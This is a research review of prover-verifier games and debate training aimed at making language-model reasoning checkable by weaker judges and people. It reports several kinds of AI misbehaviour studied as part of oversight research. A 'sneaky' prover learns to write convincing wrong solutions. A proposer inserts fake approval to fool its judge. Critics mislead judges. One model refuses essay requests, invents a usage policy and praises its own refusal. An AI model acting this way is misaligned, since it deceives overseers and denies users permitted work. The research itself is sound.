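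Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors to test whether legibility to a small model carries over to people. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was right, without a calculator or scratch paper. The team asked them to be lenient about language and concentrate on the mathematics, which was sometimes necessary because solutions could contain odd phrases, such as "since the pink frog is a green toad" in one sample. After excluding four contractors who did no better than chance, the team had 15,983 judgements.

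This design comes close to a clean test of legibility, which debate experiments usually lack. The contractors read each solution without a critique to point them to an error. They also saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the model, so a style that only made every solution more convincing would not have increased their accuracy.

The comparison model was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers and no verifier. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. People judged them less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's solutions. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors. Their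 accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where readers most need to be able to check the solution.

Over successive rounds of the game, which Kirchner and colleagues call checkability training, people checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the solutions were only as legible as the starting model's, but the model was considerably better at mathematics. The improvement claimed in the paper's title is therefore relative to training for correctness alone. The starting model had learned from derivations written by people, so the game may have preserved a human style of explanation more than it discovered a clearer one.

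A sample problem that OpenAI published illustrates the change. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model wrote that Shawna is 3² = 9 and her father is 9 × 5 = 45. After five rounds, the helpful prover stated Aliya's age, repeated that Shawna is three times as old, calculated 3 × 3 = 9, and did the same for the father. The later solution is longer and rather plodding, but a reader can compare each line with the question.

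The prompt accounts for some of this. It instructed both provers to write a detailed solution explaining every step, and instructed the helpful one to maximise the reader's understanding. The starting model was prompted with worked examples instead. However, the provers' prompt was the same in every round, so it can't explain why people judged the later helpful solutions better than the earlier ones.

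A 45-second limit also favours solutions that are quick to check. Someone might be able to verify a long proof in an hour but not in under a minute. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that timed accuracy is one of many ways to measure legibility.

### Sneaky solutions also became harder to judge

The sneaky prover's solutions also became more convincing to people. In the Shawna problem, its round 1 solution was correct until the last line, which claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. By round 3, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is now right, so to find the error the reader has to notice that the 5 in Shawna's calculation belongs only in her father's.

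Another solution from round 3 calculates what two flatmates each owe for paint to cover 1,150 square feet, when a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. It gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons, and splits the $200 between them. The quotient is actually 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. The rest of the reasoning is sensible. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose from round to round while the lowest stayed very low, which suggests that the flaws were becoming confined to fewer places.

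In an earlier pilot study, people's accuracy on these solutions fell over the rounds but remained fairly high. The pilot had ten contractors and a one-minute limit, and it showed the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the data. Of the two, only fatigue could explain the fall, since practice should have made people better at the later rounds.

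If the fall is real, people got better at judging a model that was trying to help them and worse at judging one that was trying to deceive them. That is mixed evidence by the paper's own standard, which is that people should accept correct solutions and not be fooled by similar-looking incorrect ones. Unlike people, the verifier had the advantage of being trained on each round's successful deceptions. A developer would deploy only the helpful prover, but readers would then be relying on the model being in its helpful role, and clear solutions don't show that it is.

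### How much weaker the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes. Verifiers with about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's compute produced much the same pattern, in which the helpful prover improved and the sneaky one took longer each round to find a convincing falsehood. Within this range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The team trained three kinds of purely sneaky prover to attack them. After the initial round, none beat a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps, but two could still beat one with 1/1,000 until round 4.

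With a verifier of 1/10,000, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. One answer to the Shawna problem opens with repeated promises to define "useful concepts" and concludes that the total is 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were not very legible, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds. The human judgements for this condition come from the flawed pilot.

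Kirchner and colleagues offer a plausible reason for each failure. A verifier that is too weak may be unable to check the solutions, and one that closely resembles the prover may make mistakes that the sneaky prover can easily anticipate. But the mixture of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data is an important setting, and they tuned it only for the verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute. They used the same mixture for the other sizes, and caution that poor tuning might explain why the smallest and largest verifiers did badly.

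The equal-size result matters for debate because experimenters often use a judge slightly weaker than the debaters. In DeepMind's mathematics experiment, for example, the judge was only modestly less accurate than the proposer. The OpenAI result suggests that a more capable judge could give better verdicts but put less pressure on debaters to write clearly. It doesn't show that DeepMind's judge was too strong, because a gap in accuracy is not the same as a gap in compute.

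### What carries over to debate

Unlike a judge in debate, the verifier in the OpenAI game sees one solution at a time and gets no help from a critic. Kirchner and colleagues say this makes their set-up more like consultancy. The sneaky prover never comments on the helpful prover's work, and affects it only by supplying wrong solutions that make the next verifier stricter. This is an advantage for measuring legibility, because a helpful solution has to convince the verifier by itself.

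The verifier also keeps learning throughout training, while the judge in most debate training stays fixed. When a trick fools the verifier in one round, solutions that use it appear among the incorrect examples in the next, and the verifier can learn to reject them.

Both this retraining and the prover's reward require known answers, so the method can't be used directly on the tasks debate is meant for. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to write legibly on problems with known answers and then do the same on other problems, but they trained on only one set of problems and did not test this.

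One control experiment is closer to the reward in debate. It had no helpful or sneaky role, and the prover's reward was the verifier's score, much as a debater's reward is the judge's verdict. The verifier still learned from known answers between rounds. It became more robust in some tests, but people were not statistically significantly better at judging solutions from the third round than from the first. These data come from the pilot, where fatigue could have hidden an improvement. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the main result would hold in a game that rewards only persuasion. The control also had no critic, so it can't show whether the critic in debate would make up for the missing reward for correctness.

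### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI says the helpful prover achieved half of the improvement that came from training for correctness alone.

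"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" suggests that much of the legibility tax, the accuracy lost by training for legibility, may arise because the prover had no separate reasoning trace and had to work out the answer in the same text it used to convince the verifier. Exploring several approaches or double-checking a result may help a model find the answer, but it makes the text harder to read. A model that could think first and then write up the solution might lose less accuracy, or none. DeepMind's debate experiment gives the proposer a private trace, which removes this conflict.

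The sneaky prover may also be partly responsible, since it shares its weights with the helpful one. The helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, while the sneaky prover was learning to get answers wrong. The reward is another possible cause, because it can penalise a correct solution with a low verifier score more than an incorrect one with a fairly high score, as the table of rewards shows.

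The size of the tax also depends on when the comparison model stops training. If Kirchner and colleagues had stopped it earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read, the tax would have looked smaller. They knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee object to the definition of completeness, which requires the prover to be correct on every problem. A model could get some problems wrong and still give checkable solutions to the ones it gets right. They therefore split the prover into a solver and a translator. The solver learns only to find correct answers and then stays fixed. The translator rewrites each solution for the verifier and must keep the final answer. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer and writes convincing solutions that end in a different one.

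The solver and translators were Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. The results on 1,024 grade-school problems were as follows.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

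The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time and lost almost none of its accuracy. The design nearly guarantees this, because the reward penalises any change to the answer. Kim and Lee call such a translator "faithful", meaning only that the final answer is the same. The prompt also included an instruction to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward didn't depend on whether the translator did so. A translator could replace the reasoning entirely and still count as faithful, even though its text would no longer show how the solver reached the answer.

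Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and print some examples. One problem asks for the total number of books a library lends over two days if it lends 42 on the first and three times as many on the second. Before training, the translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it stated the 42, calculated the 126, and went straight to "Answer: 168", leaving out the addition. The trained sneaky translator gave the same two steps and then answered 126. The two texts now differ in little more than their last line, and a reader has to supply the missing step to tell which is right. One example can't show that training made the translations harder to check in general, but it does show why shorter length is poor evidence that they became easier to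 check.

The 22.3% for the ordinary game is also not a clean measure of the tax. Kim and Lee's version differed from OpenAI's in its models, prompts, learning algorithm and verifier training. They stopped the game at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's score. They suggest the prover did badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary prover a private reasoning trace, which might remove much of the tax without a separate translator.

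Kirchner and colleagues had proposed such a translator for another reason as well. Training a model's working to look good to a reader might teach the model to hide its intentions, so they thought it could be better to train only the write-up. The drawback is that the text people read is then further removed from the computation that produced the answer.

### Later tests of the same idea

Several later experiments bear on parts of the OpenAI result, although the main ones use models as readers and do not repeat the timed test with people. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) revisited the finding that training for correct answers can damage legibility. They trained a small open model on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for the right answer. To score its reasoning, they deleted the final answer and asked another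 model to work out the answer, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question together. If the two answers agreed, the reasoning counted as sufficient.

Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On puzzles about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, for example, the model got more answers right, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. The decline took a different form at OpenAI, where solutions became long and chaotic.

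Yu and colleagues then added the sufficiency score to the reward. The reasoning became more sufficient, and accuracy stayed about the same. This suggests that a legibility tax isn't inevitable, but sufficiency is an easier target than checkability. Solution (c) for the odd numbers could count as sufficient, because a reader can get 2,450 from "49 terms with an average of 50" with or without seeing the question. The score rewards reasoning that points clearly to an answer, and it has no equivalent of the sneaky prover to test whether a wrong answer would fool a reader.

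In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) train a model without using a verifier's opinion. This "senior" model and a "junior", a frozen copy of the senior's starting version, write each solution together, with a coin toss at every word deciding which of them writes next. The senior earns a reward if the final answer is correct, so it does better if it reasons in a way that the junior can continue.

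On competition mathematics, the tandem-trained senior solved 54.9% of problems alone with four attempts at each, compared with 55.6% after ordinary training, a difference well within the margin of error. When the two models took turns writing whole steps, the tandem-trained senior kept 99.8% of its solo score, while the ordinarily trained senior kept 94.3%. The junior also predicted the tandem-trained senior's text better, by 8.6% on Jiao and colleagues' measure. Ordinary training increased the use of headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, while tandem training favoured phrases that connect one step to the next. Step-by-step formatting was one of the remedies that failed in DeepMind's mathematics experiment, although headings may make text look more organised.

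Reasoning can be predictable to a weaker model without being checkable, since a common mistake such as "98 ÷ 2 = 49, so there are 49 terms" may be easy for that model to predict. Jiao and colleagues themselves note that the pair can succeed without the junior understanding the senior's reasoning, for instance because one model corrects the other's errors. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) raises the related problem that reasoning can be coherent from line to line and still skip a step that only a strong model could fill in. Its alternative measure, transfer utility, concerns how useful the reasoning is to a weaker model.

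Learned verifiers are also used to train models to write better proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a verifier scores whole proofs, and its scores serve as the reward for the model that writes them. When that model had to write and assess a proof in a single response, it tended to rate the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore trained it to assess its proofs by the verifier's standards, so that it would find and fix as many problems as possible before submitting. The verifier can be used without a key of final answers, but the training aims at correct proofs, and a rigorous proof may still be too hard for a weaker reader to follow.

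## Debaters trained on question answering

OpenAI's prover was rewarded partly for correct answers, but the debaters in the earliest debate-training experiments were rewarded mainly for persuading a judge and not at all for being correct. Each had to defend an assigned answer to a question about a text that the judge could not read. In the more successful of the two main experiments, the judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, and the debaters came to quote nearly twice as many words from the text. Debate training made their arguments more useful to that judge, but whether it made their reasoning clearer is much less certain.

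### Questions about a story the judge can't see

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Most of the texts are short stories, many of them science fiction. To find questions that skimming can't answer, Pang and colleagues gave five people 40 seconds with the text and another 5 seconds to choose an answer. If most of them chose wrongly but careful readers agreed on the right answer, the question went into the hard half of the set. When new readers had no time limit, their majority answer was right on 89.1% of a sample of the hard questions.

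For each debate, experimenters keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assign one to each debater. Both debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers and the speeches, so it can't check claims about the plot. A program compares each quotation with the story and marks whether the words appear there, and quotations verified this way are the only part of a speech the judge can rely on.

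Quotation suits some questions better than others. Readers thought about 19% of the hard questions needed only a sentence or two of context, which a debater can easily quote. They thought 26% needed at least a third of the text, although they often disagreed about this. For those questions, a debater has to summarise, and the judge has to decide whether to believe the summary.

### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

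In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 on 1,586 of these questions. Earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater gave one speech without seeing the other's. The main part of a debater's reward was the judge's raw score for its answer minus the score for the other answer. The rest came from a preference model that rated each speech by itself, but further runs without it gave similar results. While training the debaters, Radhakrishnan also trained the judge to pick the correct answer.

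Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the speeches, stayed at about 67%, so the speeches were clearly useful. The first judge's scores average over debaters of every strength, so the rise shows that the judge got better at reading the speeches, not that the speeches improved. When Radhakrishnan held the judge fixed and compared debaters, stronger debaters did not clearly make it more accurate.

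The debaters quoted roughly the same amount throughout training. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, and thought that the debaters were learning to find better evidence. There was no sign that they were writing in ways people couldn't follow. However, in early runs with a fixed judge, the debaters learned to open their arguments for wrong answers with a formula: they conceded that the other answer might look right "at first glance", then claimed that a closer look favoured their own.

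This opening sounds clear and fair-minded but contains no evidence. It stopped being a problem once the judge was learning too, presumably because the judge, like OpenAI's verifier, could learn to reject it.

Verified quotations can also mislead. In one published debate, the question was where a character called Dan took another character, Blote. The correct answer was a prison, but the debater arguing for "the time machine factory" used three verified quotations, including one in which Blote thinks he has reached the assembly area. The other debater quoted the decisive passage, in which Dan says "This is where they do time", but the quotation failed the program's strict check, so the judge saw it marked as unverified.

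### Training against copies of itself

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the judge fixed during debate training and got a clearer result. Their debaters were 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, a more capable model whose only disadvantage was that it did not have the story.

Before training, this judge agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the wrong answer in half the cases. It was also overconfident. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained it on the verdicts and confidence levels of human judges from earlier experiments. After this training the judge was calibrated, so answers it gave a 70% chance of being right were right about 70% of the time.

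The debaters first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. They then practised against copies of themselves in two-turn debates, with both sides speaking at once in each turn. At each turn, one debater wrote two alternative speeches, so a single debate branched into four. The reward *r* for a speech was the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer, averaged over the branches that contained the speech.

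Arnesen and colleagues trained on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two responses more probable and the worse one less probable, while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. Ordinary DPO records only which response was better. The variant also uses the size of the difference, by setting a target for how strongly the model should prefer speech *a* to speech *b*:

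*P*(*a* over *b*) = σ(7 × (*r*ₐ − *r*_b)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

For example, suppose the two branches that follow speech *a* end with the judge 80% and 60% confident in the debater's answer, and the two that follow speech *b* end at 50% and 30%. The rewards are 0.7 and 0.4, so the target is σ(2.1), or about 0.89. If the rewards were 0.7 and 0.69, the target would be barely above one half. Calculating the rewards and the target doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

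The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this stage. On 433 hard questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained debater argued than when two copies of the untrained one did (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge also sided more often with consultants after they were trained in the same way (50% of the time, up from 36%), but it was no more accurate with them than with untrained consultants.

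### How much the opponent contributed

Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger forms of consultancy to find out why debate did better. The accuracies below are averages over all stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged side by side | 75% |
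| A debate | 77% |

Giving the judge a case for each answer to compare accounts for 7 of the 9 points of accuracy between a lone consultant and a debate. The judge was also as accurate after one turn as after two, although debaters could respond to each other only in the second. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals affected the judge's decisions. This fits poorly with the theory that debate rewards clear writing because an opponent exposes the flaws in bad arguments.

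The one-turn debates provide the best evidence that training changed the speeches. In that format, the judge reads one speech for each answer and neither speech responds to the other, so a debate looks the same as two consultants side by side. The only difference is in training, where a debater's reward depends on how its speech compares with a rival one. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant. Competition therefore seems to have made the speeches more helpful even without rebuttal.

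### What changed in the speeches

The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than those of the model trained only by imitation. The consultant quoted 70% less, though this figure varied so much that it was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech repeated its first, even though it was prompted for new material. In a published example, the second speech copies the first word for word and uses ordinary quotation marks, which the judge is instructed not to trust. If the count excludes quotations in ordinary quotation marks, part of the consultant's decline may be due to a change of format.

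Having an opponent probably discourages this kind of repetition because a speech with no new evidence looks weak next to one that has some. However, the increase in quoting may depend on the starting model, since Radhakrishnan's debaters did not quote more after training.

The published debates also show how little the extra quotations can add to an argument. In one story, the narrator plans to propose to his girlfriend, and the question is whether he wants her to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. The trained debater arguing for marriage quotes his rehearsed line about needing a wife "for at least a year or two" as proof of a long-term commitment. It then quotes a long passage in which he kicks a broken lift door, as evidence of his "steadfast commitment to marriage". Both quotations are genuine, but the first supports the other answer and the second is irrelevant.

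The opponent's rebuttal is no better, because it objects that the line about needing a wife isn't in the story and then quotes that line. The judge could dismiss this objection because the program had marked the line as genuine both times it was quoted. In a debate about another story, a trained debater repeatedly insists that it has provided direct quotations, but its speech contains none.

Most of the published speeches, from before and after debate training, break off mid-sentence, apparently at a length limit, so they can't show whether training favours shorter or longer arguments. Under a fixed limit, debaters who quote more also have less room to explain what the quotations prove.

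The largest visible change in style came from imitation, before debate training. Before imitation, the model addressed "ladies and gentlemen", numbered its points and quoted nothing. It argued in one case that the girlfriend's fixation on punctuality meant she wasn't ready for marriage. After imitation, it dropped the greetings and began to use quotations, so debate training strengthened a habit of quoting that the model had already copied from better debaters. These examples cover only two questions, which Arnesen and colleagues picked at random.

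They also tested whether the debaters had merely learned the quirks of one judge. When GPT-4o, which had no special training, judged the same models, the debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with those under the original judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the debaters learned something more general than how to persuade one judge. But GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, and an argument can persuade many judges without being clear or correct.

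### Prover–estimator debate on the same questions

Guan and Hou used QuALITY to train models for prover–estimator debate, in which the opponent estimates the probability of each sub-claim instead of looking for a flaw. The prover and estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the estimator could read the story. At the end of each debate, a judge much more capable than the debaters (GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0) ruled on the last sub-claim several times, and the majority decided.

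The estimator trained in every iteration, for up to 100 iterations, to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its estimate and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). An estimate of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false, while a constant guess of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The prover trained only in every fifth iteration, so it had at most 20 updates. Its reward encouraged it to find sub-claims that the estimator had misjudged and to reach correct answers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) specifies the game more precisely and requires the prover to state whether each estimate is too high, too low or about right.

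Neither model clearly learned anything. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout, and its accuracy hovered around 60%. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the starting model's. Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, with similar results, although the 8-billion run took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a transcript from the 3-billion model, the sub-claims have little to do with the claims they should support, and the estimator gives each a probability near 0.5, even though it is given the story.

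Guan and Hou describe an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that a game can favour honesty at equilibrium without giving models a training signal that leads them to that equilibrium. They think the failures reinforced each other. Incoherent sub-claims were hard to rule on, so the rulings were noisy. The estimator then learned little from them, and the prover had no consistent weakness to exploit. The reward did not directly require a sub-claim to be relevant to its parent claim.

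Guan and Hou attribute the problem to structure rather than small scale, but their experiment is too small to establish this. They list small models and shallow debates among its limitations, and say the results don't refute the theory. The theory assumes that the prover knows how to answer its own sub-claims, but a 1-billion-parameter model reading a long story probably doesn't. They also conclude that the agents settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with how little the prover changed, and they acknowledge that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. They did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the game was designed to solve.

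Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters also had 8 billion parameters, yet they learned to win ordinary debates about the same kind of question. Their game was easier, and they had first been trained to imitate thousands of competent speeches, whereas Guan and Hou's models started from prompts alone. For future work, Guan and Hou similarly suggest training the estimator on a curated set of claims before the game begins and limiting the prover to simple types of sub-claim, such as quoting evidence.

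### When the judge lacks ability instead of the story

A judge that can see the whole question but can't solve it is a better test of legible reasoning. In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024) used questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style set that covers subjects such as mathematics, chemistry and law. They didn't train the debaters, which were copies of GPT-4o instructed to defend an assigned answer over three turns. They trained the judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, on 500 of these debates with the correct answers attached. For comparison, they also trained both judge models on the same questions without the debates.

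| What the judge reads | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o mini judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| The question and a debate | 73.15% | 79.25% |
| The question and a debate using the best of four speeches at each turn | 75.2% | 79.75% |

An untrained GPT-3.5 judge did no better with debates than the trained one did with the question alone. The same kind of debate thus became useful only after the judge had learned to read it, which reflects a change in the judge rather than in the debaters' clarity.

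The trained judges may also have gained accuracy by recognising half-hearted arguments rather than by learning to follow the reasoning. George and colleagues note that GPT-4o's training to be helpful and harmless may limit how well it argues for answers it can tell are false. The study also had no consultancy condition, so a single explanation from GPT-4o might have helped as much as a debate. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, one of Arnesen's co-authors, calls these results "very preliminary" and contrasts them with DeepMind's failure to find a benefit on similar questions.

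Researchers disagree about what hiding the text from the judge does. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which also uses QuALITY debates, argues that it makes the outcome more sensitive to reasoning skill, because the judge can rely only on the arguments. But a debater who reasons badly can still supply the facts the judge lacks by quoting the text well. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from finding evidence and not from better checking.

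More accurate verdicts in these debates are therefore good evidence that the debaters gave the judge useful information, but only indirect evidence that they reasoned more clearly. An experimenter could separate these effects by showing one group of judges the full speeches and another group only the quotations. If both groups were equally accurate, the explanations would not have helped the judges.

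## Reinforcement learning on mathematics with a weaker judge

Two experiments in 2026 trained debaters on mathematics problems that the judge could read in full but often couldn't solve. The proposer chose its own answer instead of defending an assigned one, so training could change both its conclusions and how it argued for them. With a weaker judge, both experiments produced more accurate proposers than the same training without a critic. The text the models wrote is better evidence about legibility than their accuracy. Without a critic, DeepMind's proposer filled its solutions with made-up approval of its own reasoning. Adding a critic stopped most of this, but critics also learned to mislead the judge. Neither experiment tested whether a reader understood the solutions.

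### The games DeepMind compared

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The proposer was at first slightly less accurate than the judge but soon became more accurate. The team compared two forms of debate against RLVR and the baseline, which has no critic. In the one-critique game, the judge votes after reading the solution and a critique. In the rebuttal game, the proposer answers the critique before the judge votes, and the rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution.

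Because the reward is a share of the eight votes, a bad objection to a correct solution increases the critic's reward if it changes a single vote, even when the critic loses.

At each step, the training procedure picks one turn of the debate at random, samples several versions of it and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. When that turn is the proposer's solution, each version gets its own critique, so the proposer learns which of several solutions to the same problem holds up best against a critic that has read it. In principle, this could favour clear writing.

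### Measuring the judge as well as the proposer

A rising reward can mean that the proposer is improving or that the judge is getting worse. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with an answer key that the debate training never used. They counted the correct solutions that the judge accepted (true positives, *TP*) and rejected (false negatives, *FN*), and the incorrect ones that it accepted (false positives, *FP*) and rejected (true negatives, *TN*). The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines the four counts:

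MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

It is 1 if every verdict is right, about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The table below uses invented numbers for 100 solutions, 75 of them correct.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
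| Before training | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 77% | 0.24 |
| Fooled by the critic | 35 of 75 | 2 of 25 | 58% | 0.35 |

The judge fooled by the proposer is right 77% of the time, but a judge that accepted every solution would be right 75% of the time. The MCC shows this weakness more clearly than accuracy does. It also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, as in the last row.

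Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. In the baseline, the MCC fell steadily while the reward rose, but with a critic it stayed stable for much longer. This is good evidence that the critic helped prevent the judge from being exploited. It is weaker evidence that the solutions became more legible, because the critiques themselves may explain the stable MCC, and the paper reports no test in which the judge ruled on debate-trained solutions without critiques.

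### Recovering 45% of the gap

The proposer's accuracy on problems it had not trained on peaked at 72.63% in the baseline, 74.74% with a critic and 77.30% under RLVR. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 0.45.

The "45%" in the paper's abstract is therefore a gain of about 2 percentage points. The 45% figure is also sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from a single RLVR run. If that run had peaked one point lower, debate would have recovered 57% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point higher, 37%. The baseline figure pools three runs and the debate figure pools four. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but note that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

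The team considers it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate. In the baseline, accuracy declined as training went on, and a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solutions and partly because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

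Kenton and colleagues don't know why the peak was higher. They hypothesize that a judge that stays reliable lets the proposer learn mathematics for longer before it starts learning to persuade the judge instead. If so, the extra accuracy reflects better mathematics, and the solutions may be no clearer.

### What the proposer wrote when nobody could answer back

In the baseline, the proposer began to insert comments written as if by the judge and the absent critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied heavily on shortcuts, and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed.

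The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the same period. Its weights never changed, so the text it was reading must have caused the drop. The MCC was falling too, which suggests that the judge was checking less, not that the arguments had become clearer and easier to check. Kenton and colleagues found that its evaluations had become more superficial.

The secretary problem described earlier is an example. The judge repeated the proposer's wrong argument almost line by line and called it sound, but wrote that the secretary types letter 9 last. The proposer had letter 9 typed first, as it has to be if it lands on top of the pile. The judge had not followed the argument closely enough to notice the difference.

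These habits seem easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the RLVR proposer did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The gap was far smaller for the proposer trained to convince the judge. They attribute this to a judge's weaknesses being similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. A proposer can therefore learn a persuasive manner from a few problems and use it on others, but it has to work out a clear explanation for each problem separately.

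*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a similar result on grade-school problems, where training raised the judge's pass rate but left accuracy unchanged. Judges from other model families also missed the mistakes that this judge missed, so changing the judge may not help much.

A judge that reasons before scoring can also be deceived. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended requests, such as writing an essay, with no opponent. Judges that gave a score directly were easy to hack. Against a judge that reasoned first, one model eventually learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. The gold-standard judge, a much larger model, gave these outputs high scores. On a separate creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred them to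 the baseline model's answers about 90% of the time. A critic could have pointed out that the policy did not exist, but the experiment did not test whether that would have changed the judge's score.

### What changed when there was a critic

With a critic added, the proposer's solutions late in training did not show the kinds of hacking seen in the baseline. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

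The prompt's request for legible reasoning can't easily explain this difference, because the baseline proposer evidently received the same request and repeated its wording. The baseline still produced self-congratulation, while debate produced more ordinary mathematics. This comparison is the experiment's best evidence that a critic improves the text itself. However, it rests on a partly automated reading of transcripts rather than a clarity score, and Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which behaviours debate prevents.

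The critic developed two main strategies. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it hadn't justified, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled about the wording of the problem, for instance over whether a number should be real or complex, which sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. If the proposer regularly loses votes for skipping steps, it has a reason to write them out. Advocates of debate hope for this mechanism, but the shortcuts that survived to the end of training suggest that it was not very strong here.

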